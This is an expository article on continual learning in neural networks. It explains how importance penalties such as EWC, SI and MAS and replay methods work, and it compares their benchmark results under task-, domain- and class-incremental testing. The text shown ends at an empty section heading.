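# Why importance-penalty methods underperform replay in continual learning benchmarks

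## How importance penalties and replay work, and the three ways they are tested

Continual learning means training one machine learning model on data that change over time, so that it gains new abilities without losing earlier ones. Artificial neural networks do this badly. If a network first learns to classify one set of images and then trains only on a second set, its accuracy on the first set usually collapses, often after very little of the new training. This is called catastrophic forgetting. *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* (Van de Ven, Soures and Kudithipudi, 2024) credits the first demonstrations to McCloskey and Cohen in 1989 and Ratcliff in 1990. A few years earlier, Hinton and colleagues had expected only mild forgetting because they mistakenly thought the many small weight changes made for a new task would mostly cancel out in their effect on the old one.

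Training adjusts the network's weights (the numbers on the connections between its units) step by step to lower the loss, a measure of error, on the data at hand. When those data come only from a new task, the loss doesn't measure whether a step ruins performance on an old one. The same network can learn both tasks when training interleaves examples of the two, so the forgetting isn't caused by a lack of capacity. Practitioners in industry tend to retrain the whole network from scratch on all the data, old and new, which takes a lot of computation.

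Importance penalties and replay are two of the most popular ways to reduce forgetting without retraining on all the earlier data. An importance penalty is a term added to the training loss that penalizes moving each weight from its old value, in proportion to that weight's estimated importance for earlier tasks. Replay mixes stored or generated examples of earlier tasks into the training on a new one. On image-classification benchmarks, importance penalties can match replay under one kind of test and fall far behind it under another, and researchers have proposed several explanations. Judging those explanations requires a fairly precise understanding of what each method computes and what each test requires of the model.

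### From Bayes' rule to the EWC loss

*Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* (Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues, 2016) introduced elastic weight consolidation (EWC), one of the most widely used importance penalties. A large network can reach the same performance with many different settings of its weights, so some setting that solves the new task probably lies close to the one that solved the old task. EWC searches for it by penalizing changes to each weight, heavily for weights that matter to the old task and lightly for the rest. Findings in mice inspired the method. When a mouse learns a skill, some of its synapses enlarge and stay enlarged through later learning, and the skill disappears if experimenters erase them.

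The stiffness of the springs comes from probability theory. Kirkpatrick and colleagues gave the argument briefly, and Huszár (2017), in *On Quadratic Penalties in Elastic Weight Consolidation*, wrote out the steps. Call the old task A and the new task B, with training data $D_A$ and $D_B$, and let $\theta$ stand for the whole list of weights. On the Bayesian view, the aim is to work out how probable each possible $\theta$ is, given all the data (the posterior distribution). Bayes' rule splits this into parts:

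$$\log p(\theta \mid D_A, D_B) = \log p(D_B \mid \theta) + \log p(\theta \mid D_A) - \log p(D_B \mid D_A)$$

The first term on the right is the ordinary training loss on task B with its sign reversed. The last term does not depend on $\theta$, so training can ignore it. Huszár points out that Kirkpatrick and colleagues wrote this constant slightly wrongly, but the error does not affect the method. The middle term is the posterior after task A, which serves as the prior for task B and contains everything the old data contribute. A learner with the exact $p(\theta \mid D_A)$ could therefore discard the old data and still be solving the same problem as a learner that trains on both data sets together.

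Nobody can compute the exact posterior for a neural network, though, so EWC substitutes a Gaussian for it. The technique is known as the Laplace approximation. Training on task A ended at some weights $\theta^*_A$, which sit at a local peak of the posterior. The slope there is zero, so in a Taylor expansion around $\theta^*_A$ the first term that varies with $\theta$ is the quadratic one:

$$-\log p(\theta \mid D_A) \approx \tfrac{1}{2}(\theta - \theta^*_A)^\top H\,(\theta - \theta^*_A) + \text{constant}$$

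Here $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the old task's loss. It measures how sharply that loss curves upward in each direction from $\theta^*_A$. The approximation can be very good close to $\theta^*_A$, but it isn't guaranteed to be accurate far away.

The Hessian is expensive too, and EWC replaces it with the Fisher information, a matrix that measures how sensitive the network's predictions are to its weights. For a single weight $i$, van de Ven (2025), in *On the Computation of the Fisher Information in Continual Learning*, gives the definition as

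$$F_i = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D_A}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_{\theta^*_A}(y \mid x)} \left[ \left( \frac{\partial \log p_\theta(y \mid x)}{\partial \theta_i} \right)^2 \right]_{\theta = \theta^*_A}$$

The Fisher information for weight $i$ measures how sensitive the trained network's predictions on the old task are to that weight. For an input $x$ from the old task and a label $y$ drawn from the network's predicted probabilities, the sensitivity is the rate at which the log-probability of $y$ changes as weight $i$ changes. The Fisher information is the average of the squared sensitivity over inputs and labels, though published implementations compute it in several different ways. The full matrix also has an entry for each pair of weights, which is the average product of their sensitivities. Kirkpatrick and colleagues chose the Fisher information because it matches the second derivative of the loss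 near a minimum, needs only first derivatives, and never produces a penalty that rewards moving the weights. Huszár states the link as $H \approx N_A F + H_{\text{prior}}$, where $N_A$ is the number of training examples in task A and $H_{\text{prior}}$ comes from the prior on the weights before any training, which EWC leaves out. The match requires the network's predictions for task A to be nearly perfect.

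As a final, drastic simplification, EWC keeps only the diagonal of the Fisher matrix, one importance value per weight, and drops every interaction between weights, because the full matrix would be too large. For handwritten digits, van de Ven, Tuytelaars and Tolias (2022), in *Three types of incremental learning*, used a network with two hidden layers of 400 units, or about 480,000 weights. The full matrix for that small network would have some 230 billion entries.

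Because the diagonal approximation ignores interactions between weights, it can penalize harmless changes too much and damaging ones too little. Suppose the network's output depends only on the sum of two weights. Raising one weight and lowering the other by the same amount doesn't change the output, so the penalty under the full matrix is zero, but the diagonal approximation penalizes both changes. If both weights instead rise by the same amount, the diagonal penalty is half the full one.

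Put together, the loss that EWC minimizes on task B is

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathcal{L}_B(\theta) + \frac{\lambda}{2} \sum_i F_i\,(\theta_i - \theta^*_{A,i})^2$$

where $\mathcal{L}_B$ is the loss on task B alone, $i$ runs over all the weights, $\theta_i$ is the current value of weight $i$, $\theta^*_{A,i}$ is its value at the end of task A, and $F_i$ is its Fisher value on task A's data. The strength $\lambda$ sets how much the old task counts against the new one. At zero the penalty vanishes and the network simply trains on B, and at very large values every weight with a nonzero $F_i$ is as good as frozen.

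Taken literally, the derivation requires $\lambda$ to equal $N_A$. Huszár explains the adjustable $\lambda$ by a known fault of the Laplace approximation, which with finite data tends to yield too narrow a Gaussian and therefore too much confidence in the old weights. Experimenters usually try a range of values and keep the best. *Three scenarios for continual learning* (van de Ven and Tolias, 2019) follows this practice but objects to it, because it scores each candidate value on data from all the tasks at once, which a continual learner is not supposed to have.

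### Online EWC, SI and MAS

With a third task the bookkeeping starts to matter. In the usual reading of the original method, EWC adds a separate quadratic term for each earlier task, centred on the weights as they stood at the end of that task. The storage then grows with every task. Huszár argued for a single penalty centred on the most recent weights (whether the stack of separate penalties counts old data twice is a dispute of its own). Schwarz, Luketina and colleagues (2018), in *Progress & Compress*, turned the proposal into online EWC. It keeps one running sum of Fisher values,

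$$\tilde{F}_i^{(k)} = \gamma\,\tilde{F}_i^{(k-1)} + F_i^{(k)}$$

with $k$ counting the tasks and $\gamma$ a decay factor, normally at or a little below one. If $\gamma$ is 0.9, a task's Fisher values have shrunk to about a third of their original size ten tasks later, so the method lets old tasks fade on purpose. It also accepts a further approximation. Each Fisher value describes the network at the weights where someone measured it, and the sum goes on using it after the weights have moved. Schwarz and colleagues acknowledge this and call recomputing the old values infeasible.

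Synaptic intelligence (SI) estimates importance during training. Zenke, Poole and Ganguli (2017), in *Continual Learning Through Synaptic Intelligence*, observed that the total fall in the loss over a training run splits exactly, in the limit of very small steps, into one contribution per weight. At each step the contribution of weight $i$ is the distance it moved times the downhill slope of the loss in its direction. Adding these up over task $k$ gives $\omega_i^{(k)}$. The importance is then

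$$\Omega_i = \sum_k \frac{\omega_i^{(k)}}{\left(\Delta_i^{(k)}\right)^2 + \xi}$$

where $\Delta_i^{(k)}$ is the weight's net movement during task $k$ and $\xi$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. For plain gradient descent the running sum is especially easy to keep: as the review *Theories of synaptic memory consolidation and intelligent plasticity for continual learning* (2024) explains, each weight need only add up the squares of its own updates.

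*Continual Learning Mechanisms Compose for Long-Horizon Memorization* (2026), a recent paper that still uses SI, explains the division by saying that a weight counts for more if it reduced the loss with less movement. Geometrically, if the loss along one weight is a quadratic bowl with curvature $h$, moving a distance $\Delta$ to the bottom lowers the loss by $\tfrac{1}{2}h\Delta^2$, and dividing by $\Delta^2$ gives half the curvature. In this idealized case, SI recovers the quantity that EWC is meant to estimate, without a separate pass over the data. Real training is noisier, and Zenke and colleagues note that estimating slopes from small batches of examples tends to inflate $\omega$, so the penalty strength must usually come down.

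Memory aware synapses (MAS) takes the loss out of the calculation. Once training has converged, the slope of the loss is close to zero almost everywhere, which makes it an awkward thing to measure importance with. Aljundi, Babiloni and colleagues (2017), in *Memory Aware Synapses*, measured the sensitivity of the network's output instead. For each input they take the squared length of the output vector, find how fast it changes with each weight, and average the size of that change over the inputs:

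$$\Omega_i = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \left| \frac{\partial\, \lVert f_\theta(x_n) \rVert^2}{\partial \theta_i} \right|$$

Here $f_\theta(x_n)$ is the output for input $x_n$ and $N$ is the number of inputs. The calculation needs no labels, so it works on any images, including those the network meets after deployment. The Fisher information defined above needs no true labels either, because it draws its labels from the network's predictions, so Aljundi and colleagues are only partly fair in listing label-free calculation as an advantage over EWC.

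Their more telling criticism is that SI will underrate weights that matter a great deal but barely move, as some may in a network that starts from pretrained weights. The formula does have this effect. Van de Ven and Tolias set $\xi$ to 0.1, which gives a weight that moved by 0.1 in the bowl-shaped example only about an eleventh of the importance it would have had without $\xi$.

SI and MAS use the same kind of quadratic penalty as EWC but compute the importance values differently. None of the four methods needs old images once these values have been computed, so they are called exemplar-free.

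### Replay and distillation

Replay comes closer to the naive remedy of training on everything. Its simplest version keeps a buffer, a limited set of old examples with their labels, and draws on it at every training step. In the 2022 comparison by van de Ven and colleagues, the standard buffer held 100 images per class, against roughly 6,000 training images for each handwritten digit. Each step used equal numbers of new and replayed images, and the total loss weighted the two by how many tasks the network had seen:

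$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{total}} = \frac{1}{K}\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{current}} + \left(1 - \frac{1}{K}\right)\mathcal{L}_{\text{replay}}$$

During the fifth task ($K = 5$), the current data count for one fifth of the loss and the replayed data for four fifths. Both parts are ordinary classification losses, and replay requires no estimate of which weights matter.

Other methods use the same buffer differently. Averaged gradient episodic memory (A-GEM) minimizes the loss on the new data alone, but whenever a training step would conflict with lowering the loss on the buffered examples, it removes the conflicting part of the step. iCaRL also uses the stored examples at test time, assigning each image to the class whose stored examples are on average most similar to it in the network's internal features.

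Kirkpatrick and colleagues thought replay impractical for large numbers of tasks because the memory it needs would grow in proportion to the number of tasks. Privacy rules can also forbid keeping old data at all. Generative replay avoids storing examples by training a second network to imitate the old inputs. In the version that van de Ven and colleagues tested, this generator is a variational autoencoder, a network that learns to compress images into short codes and to rebuild images from codes, so that random codes yield new images. After each task, the experimenter freezes a copy of the generator and a copy of the classifier. During the next task, the frozen generator produces images, the frozen classifier labels each with its most likely class, and the labeled images join the training data. The generator must also train on its own replayed images, or it would forget the earlier tasks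 too. Good generators are hard to train on complex pictures, so some variants generate internal features of the network instead of pixels. The generator also adds parameters, and in the 2022 comparison the methods with generative models used up to three times as many as the others.

Learning without forgetting, a method by Li and Hoiem, runs the current task's images through a frozen copy of the network from before the task began and records the output probabilities, so it needs neither a buffer nor a generator. It then trains the network both to classify the new images correctly and to keep reproducing the recorded probabilities. Suppose the old task was telling 0 from 1 and the new one is telling 2 from 3. The frozen copy might rate a certain 2 as 70% likely to be a 0 and 30% likely to be a 1. Both labels are wrong, but training the network to reproduce these probabilities helps preserve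 the function that separated 0 from 1.

Training one network to match another's probabilities is called distillation. It usually uses a temperature $T$, which divides the network's raw scores before they become probabilities. With raw scores of 4 and 0 for two classes, the probabilities are about 98% and 2% at a temperature of 1, and about 88% and 12% at a temperature of 2. The higher temperature makes the smaller probabilities large enough to learn from.

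Researchers disagree on how to classify learning without forgetting. Van de Ven and Tolias counted it as replay in 2019 because it adds input-and-target pairs to the training data. In 2022 van de Ven and colleagues classed it as functional regularization, which penalizes changes in the network's outputs rather than its weights. The 2024 review by van de Ven and colleagues bases the distinction on where the old labels are kept. Replay in the strict sense stores both old inputs and their labels outside the network, whereas functional regularization gets the labels from the network itself or a copy of it. By this criterion generative replay is usually functional regularization too, since the frozen classifier supplies its labels, and van de Ven and colleagues accept this conclusion. The choice is partly a matter of taste, but it changes the meaning of claims that "regularization" fails or that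 "replay" is necessary. Importance penalties count as regularization under every scheme.

### Three test conditions on one set of digits

Researchers usually build a benchmark by dividing an existing collection of labelled images into tasks. MNIST contains 70,000 small greyscale images of handwritten digits, 60,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. Split MNIST divides them into five tasks of two digits each: 0 and 1, then 2 and 3, and so on up to 8 and 9. The network trains on each task in turn, with as many passes over that task's images as the experimenter allows, but without free access to the other tasks' images.

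Researchers for some time compared results on split MNIST that were not comparable, because they put different questions to the trained network. Van de Ven and Tolias sorted the tests into three conditions according to task identity, the information which task a given input belongs to. Take a test image of a 3, from the second task:

| Condition | Task identity at test time | Question about the image | Right answer |
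|---|---|---|---|
| Task-incremental | given | This is a 2 or a 3. Is it the first or the second of the pair? | second |
| Domain-incremental | not given, and not needed | Is it the first or the second digit of its pair, whichever pair that is? (That is, even or odd?) | odd |
| Class-incremental | not given, and needed | Which of the ten digits is it? | 3 |

All three can use the same images and the same order of tasks. Van de Ven and colleagues distinguish them by the function the network has to learn. The task-incremental function takes the image $x$ and the task $c$ and returns $y$, the position within the pair. The domain-incremental function takes only $x$ and returns $y$, while the class-incremental function takes only $x$ and must return both $c$ and $y$. A class-incremental network doesn't have to name the task explicitly, but when it answers "3" it has implicitly placed the image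 in the second task. To do so, it must tell a 3 from a 1 or an 8, digits that were never in the same task as 3 during training.

The domain-incremental version of split MNIST is a little artificial. Even and odd are recognizable categories, but in their 2022 experiments van de Ven and colleagues paired the digits at random, with new pairs for each run, so the two categories were arbitrary groups of five digits. In more natural cases, the categories stay the same while the surroundings change, as when a system must recognize the same objects indoors and outdoors. Permuted MNIST, another common benchmark, works this way. Every task contains all ten digits, and each task scrambles the pixels by its own fixed rule.

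### Output layers and scores

The three conditions usually go with different output layers. The last layer of a classifier has one unit per possible answer, and each unit produces a raw score. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one, so when one answer's probability rises, the total for the others falls. The important difference between the output layers is which units the softmax includes.

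In the task-incremental condition, each task normally has its own output layer, called a "head". For split MNIST, this means five heads of two units each. Task identity determines which head is active during both training and testing, so the units for 2 and 3 never compete with those for 0 and 1. In the domain-incremental condition, all five tasks share the same two output units. In the class-incremental condition, each digit has its own unit in a shared layer of ten, so old and new digits compete directly.

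Papers differ on whether class-incremental training should include the output units for digits the network has not yet seen. Van de Ven and Tolias activated only the units for classes seen so far. Van de Ven and colleagues kept all ten active from the start because the Bayesian interpretation of the importance penalties requires it. They reported little difference between the two choices.

Van de Ven and Tolias distinguish "task-incremental" from "separate heads" because a network can also use task identity in its hidden layers, for instance by switching off a different set of units for each task. Some authors treat the two terms as synonyms.

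The usual score is average final accuracy. After the last of $T$ tasks, the experimenter measures the share of correct answers on the test images of each task and takes the plain mean:

$$\bar{a} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} a_t$$

with $a_t$ the accuracy on task $t$ at the end of all training. The mean hides a good deal. The 2024 review gives the example of two networks that each learn two tasks. One forgets the first completely and masters the second; the other keeps the first perfectly and learns nothing of the second. Both score 50%, though one suffers from forgetting and the other from rigidity, the loss of the ability to learn anything new. To tell them apart, one has to look at how well the network did on each task just after learning it, and how that accuracy changed later.

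The same score also means different things under different conditions. A network that gets the last task of split MNIST entirely right and retains nothing else averages about 20% in the class-incremental condition if it labels every image an 8 or a 9, because it scores 100% on one task and zero on the other four. In the task-incremental condition, it chooses only between the two digits in the image's task, so guessing gets about half the older images right and the average is about 60%.

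Benchmark papers report two reference points alongside every method. The lower one is fine-tuning, which trains the network on each task in turn with no protection against forgetting. The upper one is joint training, which uses the data of all tasks together. In the 2022 comparison, joint training got the same total number of training steps as the sequential methods, so any advantage it had came from training on the tasks together and not from training longer.

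Van de Ven and colleagues consider fine-tuning too weak a baseline for the task-incremental condition. When task identity is always known, one can split the available weights into several small networks and train one per task, so that learning a later task cannot damage performance on an earlier one. A method that shares a single network across tasks must outperform these separate networks to show that sharing helps.

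## Direct comparisons on shared benchmarks

Before 2019, Kirkpatrick et al. and Zenke et al. had found that EWC worked well, while two other groups had found that it failed dramatically. To make such results comparable, van de Ven and Tolias ran penalties and replay under all three test conditions, with one network architecture and one training schedule per benchmark. The claim that penalties fail when the network must infer the task largely rests on this study and its successors.

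### Split and permuted MNIST

On split MNIST, every method used a network with two hidden layers of 400 units and trained for 2,000 steps per task, with 128 images per step. Permuted MNIST had ten tasks, hidden layers of 1,000 units and 5,000 steps per task. Replay methods added 128 replayed images to each step. Generative replay came in a plain version and a version with distillation. Van de Ven and Tolias repeated each experiment 20 times with different random seeds. The average final accuracies, in percent, were:

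| Method | Split, task-incremental | Split, domain-incremental | Split, class-incremental | Permuted, task-incremental | Permuted, domain-incremental | Permuted, class-incremental |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 87.2 | 59.2 | 19.9 | 81.8 | 78.5 | 17.3 |
| EWC | 98.6 | 64.0 | 20.0 | 94.7 | 94.3 | 25.0 |
| Online EWC | 99.1 | 64.3 | 20.0 | 96.0 | 94.4 | 33.9 |
| SI | 99.1 | 65.4 | 20.0 | 94.8 | 95.3 | 29.3 |
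| Learning without forgetting | 99.6 | 71.5 | 23.9 | 69.8 | 72.6 | 22.6 |
| Generative replay | 99.5 | 95.7 | 90.8 | 92.5 | 95.1 | 92.2 |
| Generative replay with distillation | 99.6 | 96.8 | 91.8 | 97.5 | 97.4 | 96.4 |
| Joint training | 99.7 | 98.4 | 97.9 | 97.7 | 97.6 | 97.6 |

Van de Ven and Tolias gave the penalties one advantage in this comparison by choosing each penalty's strength according to its score on the test images. They object to such tuning but used it to give generative replay's competitors the best possible chance. Generative replay had no comparable strength to tune, because the number of tasks determines its loss weights.

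On split MNIST, all methods except fine-tuning scored within about a percentage point of each other when given task identity. Without it, the penalties helped little, even in the domain-incremental condition, where guessing scores 50% because there are only two possible answers. If the network got the last task almost entirely right, accuracy on the other four tasks must have averaged about 49% under fine-tuning and 55% under EWC. It averaged about 95% under generative replay. In the class-incremental condition, all three penalties scored within about a tenth of a point of fine-tuning, near the 20% a network gets by only ever answering with the last two digits.

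Van de Ven and Tolias also tested replay with stored images, using buffers of different sizes. In the class-incremental condition, one stored image per class was enough to beat every penalty on both benchmarks. For split MNIST, that means ten images, or 7,840 pixel values. Online EWC stores more than a hundred times as many numbers, because it keeps an importance value and an old weight value for each of the network's roughly 480,000 weights. A lack of storage therefore doesn't explain why the penalties did worse. Replay with stored images needed many more images to match generative replay, however, and on permuted MNIST even 50,000 were too few to match generative replay with distillation.

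### Why permuted MNIST is kinder to the penalties

On permuted MNIST in the domain-incremental condition, the penalties scored between 94.3% and 95.3%, and plain generative replay scored 95.1%. On split MNIST in the same condition, the penalties trailed replay by more than 30 points. So the lack of task identity at test time can't be enough by itself to make importance penalties fall behind replay.

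Part of the difference probably comes from how much the tasks resemble each other. In split MNIST, digits from different tasks can look alike but require opposite answers. If 3 is the second digit of its pair and 8 is the first of its own, training the network to answer "first" for an 8 also pulls its answer for a 3 towards "first", because the two digits share most of their strokes. In permuted MNIST, each task rearranges the pixels differently, so a 3 from one task looks nothing like an 8 from another. The fine-tuning scores fit this account. A network with no protection against forgetting still averaged 78.5% over ten permuted tasks, where guessing would score 10%.

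Van de Ven and Tolias found that learning without forgetting did worse than fine-tuning on permuted MNIST when task identity was provided (69.8% against 81.8%). They suggested that this was because the inputs of different tasks were uncorrelated. The method preserves the network's old outputs on the new task's images, but outputs on unrelated scrambled images carry little information about the old task. The same lack of correlation should help an importance penalty, because the tasks conflict less.

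A second possible reason comes from the formula for the Fisher information. In the first layer, the gradient for a weight is proportional to the brightness of its input pixel. If a pixel is black in every image of a task, its weights get a Fisher value of exactly zero, and EWC's penalty for that task doesn't restrict them. Van de Ven and Tolias padded the permuted images to 32 by 32 pixels, so at least 240 of the 1,024 pixels are always black in any one task, and each permutation puts them in different places. A new task can therefore use many first-layer weights that the penalty doesn't restrict. In split MNIST, by contrast, the digits of all five tasks occupy the same central pixels. Both explanations are inferences from the set-up, and the comparison didn't test them separately.

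In the class-incremental version of permuted MNIST, the model must identify both the digit and the permutation, so there are 100 possible answers. The penalties gave some protection, with accuracies of 25% to 34%, clearly better than the 17.3% from fine-tuning. Generative replay reached 92.2%.

Oddly, task identity hardly seems to help in the permuted results. EWC scored 94.7% with it and 94.3% without. Van de Ven and Tolias suspected that the network was using task identity in the wrong place, since knowing how the pixels are scrambled should be most useful in the early layers, and separate heads use it only in the last layer. They tested this by switching off a different random subset of hidden units for each task. EWC's score rose to 96.9%, and fine-tuning's rose from 81.8% to 90.4%. A task-incremental score thus depends partly on how the network uses task identity.

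### Stored images and a harder benchmark

MNIST digits are easy to classify and generate, and van de Ven and Tolias acknowledged that generative replay might not do as well on more complicated images. Van de Ven and colleagues addressed this in a 2022 comparison, which also repeated split MNIST with similar results. In the task-incremental condition, EWC scored 99.1% and replay with 100 stored images per digit scored 99.0%. EWC scored 63.0% to replay's 93.8% in the domain-incremental condition, and 20.6% to replay's 88.8% in the class-incremental condition.

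The next experiment used CIFAR-100, a collection of small colour photographs in 100 classes, split into ten tasks of ten classes. The network had five convolutional layers, which scan an image for local patterns, followed by two fully connected layers of 2,000 units. The convolutional layers were pretrained on CIFAR-10, a similar collection with different classes, and stayed frozen throughout, so the penalties only had to protect the layers above them. Over ten random seeds, EWC scored 76.3%, 21.7% and 8.2% in the three conditions. Replay with 100 stored images per class scored 76.4%, 39.0% and 37.6%.

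The tie between the two methods when task identity is given is more informative here than on MNIST, because fine-tuning scored only 61.4% and joint training 78.8%. EWC closed most of that gap. But a set of ten separate small networks scored 76.8%, so neither method showed any benefit from sharing one network across tasks. In the class-incremental condition, EWC scored half a point above fine-tuning's 7.7%.

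The replay buffer for CIFAR-100 was large relative to the dataset. It held 100 of the 500 training images per class, or a fifth of the data, while the same number per class is under 2% of MNIST. Even with this buffer, replay on CIFAR-100 scored 12 points below joint training, which reached 49.8% in the class-incremental condition.

Replay was also far from uniformly successful on these photographs. These are the class-incremental scores of several other methods in the same comparison:

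- Generative replay of whole images scored 9.7%, barely better than EWC. With task identity it scored 71.4%, about five points worse than EWC.
- Generative replay of internal features scored 25.8%.
- A-GEM, which uses the buffer only to correct training steps, scored 20.4%.
- Learning without forgetting scored 25.6%.
- A generative classifier, which learns a separate generative model for each class and picks the class whose model suits the image best, scored 46.8% without replaying anything.

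The best and worst replay methods differ by 28 points, nearly as much as replay with stored images and EWC differ (29 points), so treating "replay" as one method with a single effect would be misleading. Learning without forgetting keeps no old images and still does much better than EWC in this condition. Its advantage was much smaller on split MNIST, where it scored 21.9% and EWC scored 20.6% in the 2022 comparison.

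Van de Ven and colleagues conclude that replay was the only strategy to rank among the top performers in all three conditions. They suspect that penalties fail in the class-incremental condition because they offer no way to compare classes that never appear together in training.

### Training the whole network from scratch

Masana and colleagues (2020) surveyed the field in *Class-incremental learning* and ran many of its methods in one code framework. They also split CIFAR-100 into ten tasks of ten classes, but trained the whole network from scratch. They used ResNet-32, a convolutional network with shortcut connections that let signals skip layers. They tested EWC, SI, MAS and a hybrid penalty that combines EWC's and SI's importance estimates, and averaged the results over ten runs.

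When the network had task identity, the penalties did much worse than in the 2022 comparison. After ten tasks, EWC averaged 56.7%, SI 53.1% and MAS 58.6%, compared with 38.3% for fine-tuning. Learning without forgetting, which also stores no old images, averaged 76.6%, at least 18 points above each penalty. Masana and colleagues didn't report replay in this condition, but these results weaken the idea that penalties work well whenever they have task identity. One plausible reason for the lower scores is that the penalties had to protect every layer, whereas van de Ven and colleagues had frozen the convolutional layers. The two studies also tuned their methods differently, so the cause is hard to settle.

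Without task identity, the four penalties scored between 13.1% and 14.0%. Ordinary fine-tuning scored 7.9%. The fairest baseline, which scored 10.1%, is fine-tuning that leaves the output weights of earlier classes unchanged, since these weights would otherwise drift when no old images are present. Plain replay with a buffer of 2,000 images, or 20 per class by the end, scored 37.9%. Van de Ven and colleagues got almost the same score with five times as many images, though the networks differ too much for a direct comparison.

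Masana and colleagues also combined the two families by adding a penalty to replay with a buffer of 2,000 images. Accuracy dropped from 37.9% with the buffer alone to 28.1% with EWC, 18.9% with MAS and 18.5% with SI. The drop suggests that the penalties were also preventing the network from learning something useful. If they had merely lacked information about the old classes, adding one to a buffer that supplied this information should have done little harm.

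But the way they set the penalty strength may have contributed. For each new task, the procedure first measures the accuracy fine-tuning can reach on it. It then starts with a strong penalty and repeatedly weakens it until accuracy on the new task comes within a set margin of the fine-tuning result. The search stops there, even if a weaker penalty would have given a better average over all tasks.

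The harm also didn't generalize to other data. Masana and colleagues tested a collection of faces because its tasks differ little from one another. They split it into 25 tasks of 40 people each, with a buffer of 5,000 images, and EWC with replay did better than replay alone. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, both plain replay and EWC with replay outperformed some more elaborate replay methods, which usually beat them elsewhere. EWC with replay also seemed to do much better on CIFAR-100 when the first task contained half the classes. A larger first task gives the network more varied features early on, so a penalty that preserves those features does less harm.

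### A comparison at equal memory

A replay method can always improve by storing more images, until it becomes joint training. *Class-Incremental Learning*, a survey by Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2023), therefore calls for comparisons that give every method the same memory budget. *A continual learning survey*, by De Lange, Aljundi and colleagues (2019), had already compared penalties and replay this way, but only in the task-incremental setting.

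They split Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, into ten tasks of 20 classes each. Their standard network had about 3.5 million weights. They set the buffer at 4,500 images, or about 22 per class, which they estimated would take as much memory as the network, and so as much as the penalties need for their importance values. They tuned the methods with the same stepwise weakening procedure that Masana and colleagues later adopted, and allowed a 20% drop in accuracy on the new task.

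With the tasks in random order, the average final accuracies were:

| Method | Accuracy (%) | Average forgetting (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 21.3 | 26.9 |
| SI | 33.9 | 15.8 |
| Plain replay | 37.3 | 9.2 |
| EWC | 42.4 | 7.5 |
| MAS | 46.9 | 1.6 |
| iCaRL | 47.3 | −1.1 |
| Joint training | 55.7 | not applicable |

Forgetting here means the accuracy on a task just after learning it minus the accuracy at the end. The negative value for iCaRL means old tasks improved slightly as the network learned new ones. iCaRL combines stored images with distillation and a different way of classifying, so plain replay is the cleaner comparison. EWC beat plain replay by five points, and MAS beat it by almost ten. When De Lange and colleagues doubled the buffer to 9,000 images, plain replay rose to 42.4% and matched EWC.

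Task order and network size could change these rankings. When the tasks ran from easy to hard, EWC fell to 34.1%, below plain replay's 38.3%, but it beat plain replay by eight points when they ran from hard to easy. MAS stayed ahead of plain replay in all three orders. Widening the network lowered EWC's score from 42.4% to 31.1% but barely affected MAS. SI gained about nine points on the standard network when De Lange and colleagues added dropout, which randomly switches off units during training to reduce overfitting.

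In the task-incremental condition, penalty methods can outperform replay at equal memory, depending on the penalty, the network and the order of the tasks. Results differ so much between penalties and between network sizes that it is hard to say the two families are simply level.

### DER++ against EWC, online EWC and SI

The replay method in many recent comparisons is DER++, a version of dark experience replay. Buzzega, Boschini and colleagues (2020), in *Dark Experience for General Continual Learning*, built it by adding a form of distillation to ordinary replay. The buffer holds an old image $x$, its correct label $y$ and the raw output scores $z$ that the network produced when it stored the image. The loss is

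$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{current}} + \alpha\,\mathbb{E}\,\lVert z - h_\theta(x)\rVert^2 + \beta\,\mathbb{E}\,\ell\big(y, f_\theta(x)\big)$$

where $h_\theta(x)$ is the network's present output scores for the image, $f_\theta(x)$ is the probabilities computed from them, and $\ell$ is the ordinary classification loss. The averages run over images drawn from the buffer, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set the weight of each term. The middle term asks the network to reproduce its old scores, including those for the wrong classes. The last term is ordinary replay. The method decides at random which images to keep, in such a way that every image seen so far has the same chance of being in the buffer, so it doesn't need to know when one task ends and another begins.

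Buzzega and colleagues compared DER++, a replay method, with online EWC, SI and other methods, using ten runs for each. They trained ResNet18 networks from scratch on CIFAR-10, split into five tasks of two classes, and on Tiny ImageNet, split into ten tasks of 20. They found the gap between DER++ and the two penalties so large that it "appears unbridgeable". They think the penalties fail because an importance value measured during an early task can become unreliable later, but their scores alone don't support this explanation over others. For each method, they also used a single group of settings in both the task- and class-incremental conditions, chosen for the best average over the two. A penalty might need a different strength in each condition, in which case sharing settings would lower its scores in both.

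In *Continual Learning through Control Minimization* (preprint, February 2026), De Haan, Taoudi-Benchekroun and colleagues reran EWC, online EWC, SI and DER++, tuning each method separately for each condition. They gave DER++ a buffer of only 200 images and averaged results over five seeds. For split MNIST, they trained a small network from scratch. For the photographs, they used a pretrained ResNet18 as a frozen feature extractor and trained only a hidden layer and an output layer on top of it. They wanted to see whether the penalties would still fail when the network already had good features and couldn't lose them.

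On split CIFAR-10 in the class-incremental condition, EWC scored 20.9%, online EWC 21.2% and SI 19.8%, all close to fine-tuning's 19.6%. DER++, a replay method, scored 62.3%, and the preprint's new replay-free method scored 50.2%. The features stayed fixed in this test, so damage to them can't have caused the penalties' failure. On split MNIST in the same condition, the three penalties scored about 20% and DER++ scored 71.1%.

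With task identity, EWC scored 95.5% on split CIFAR-10, the replay method DER++ scored 95.4%, and fine-tuning scored 95.5%. The pretrained features made each two-class task so easy that even fine-tuning forgot almost nothing, so the tie is not evidence that EWC protects old tasks as well as replay does.

On Split Tiny ImageNet, the penalties scored between 4.6% and 4.8% in the class-incremental condition, and DER++ reached only 10.5%. A buffer of 200 images for 200 classes holds about one image per class, which was enough to beat the penalties, as it had been on MNIST, but not to produce a useful classifier. When task identity was provided, DER++ scored 39.0% and the penalties between 34.2% and 35.5%.

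De Haan and colleagues give joint training a class-incremental score of 60.0% on Tiny ImageNet, so replay appears to have closed only a small part of the gap. However, that ceiling may come from a different network. For both sets of photographs, the joint-training scores match, after rounding, those that Buzzega and colleagues reported for a complete ResNet18 trained from scratch. If the scores come from that network, they don't measure how well a frozen feature extractor with two trainable layers could do on all the data at once.

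### The gap by test condition

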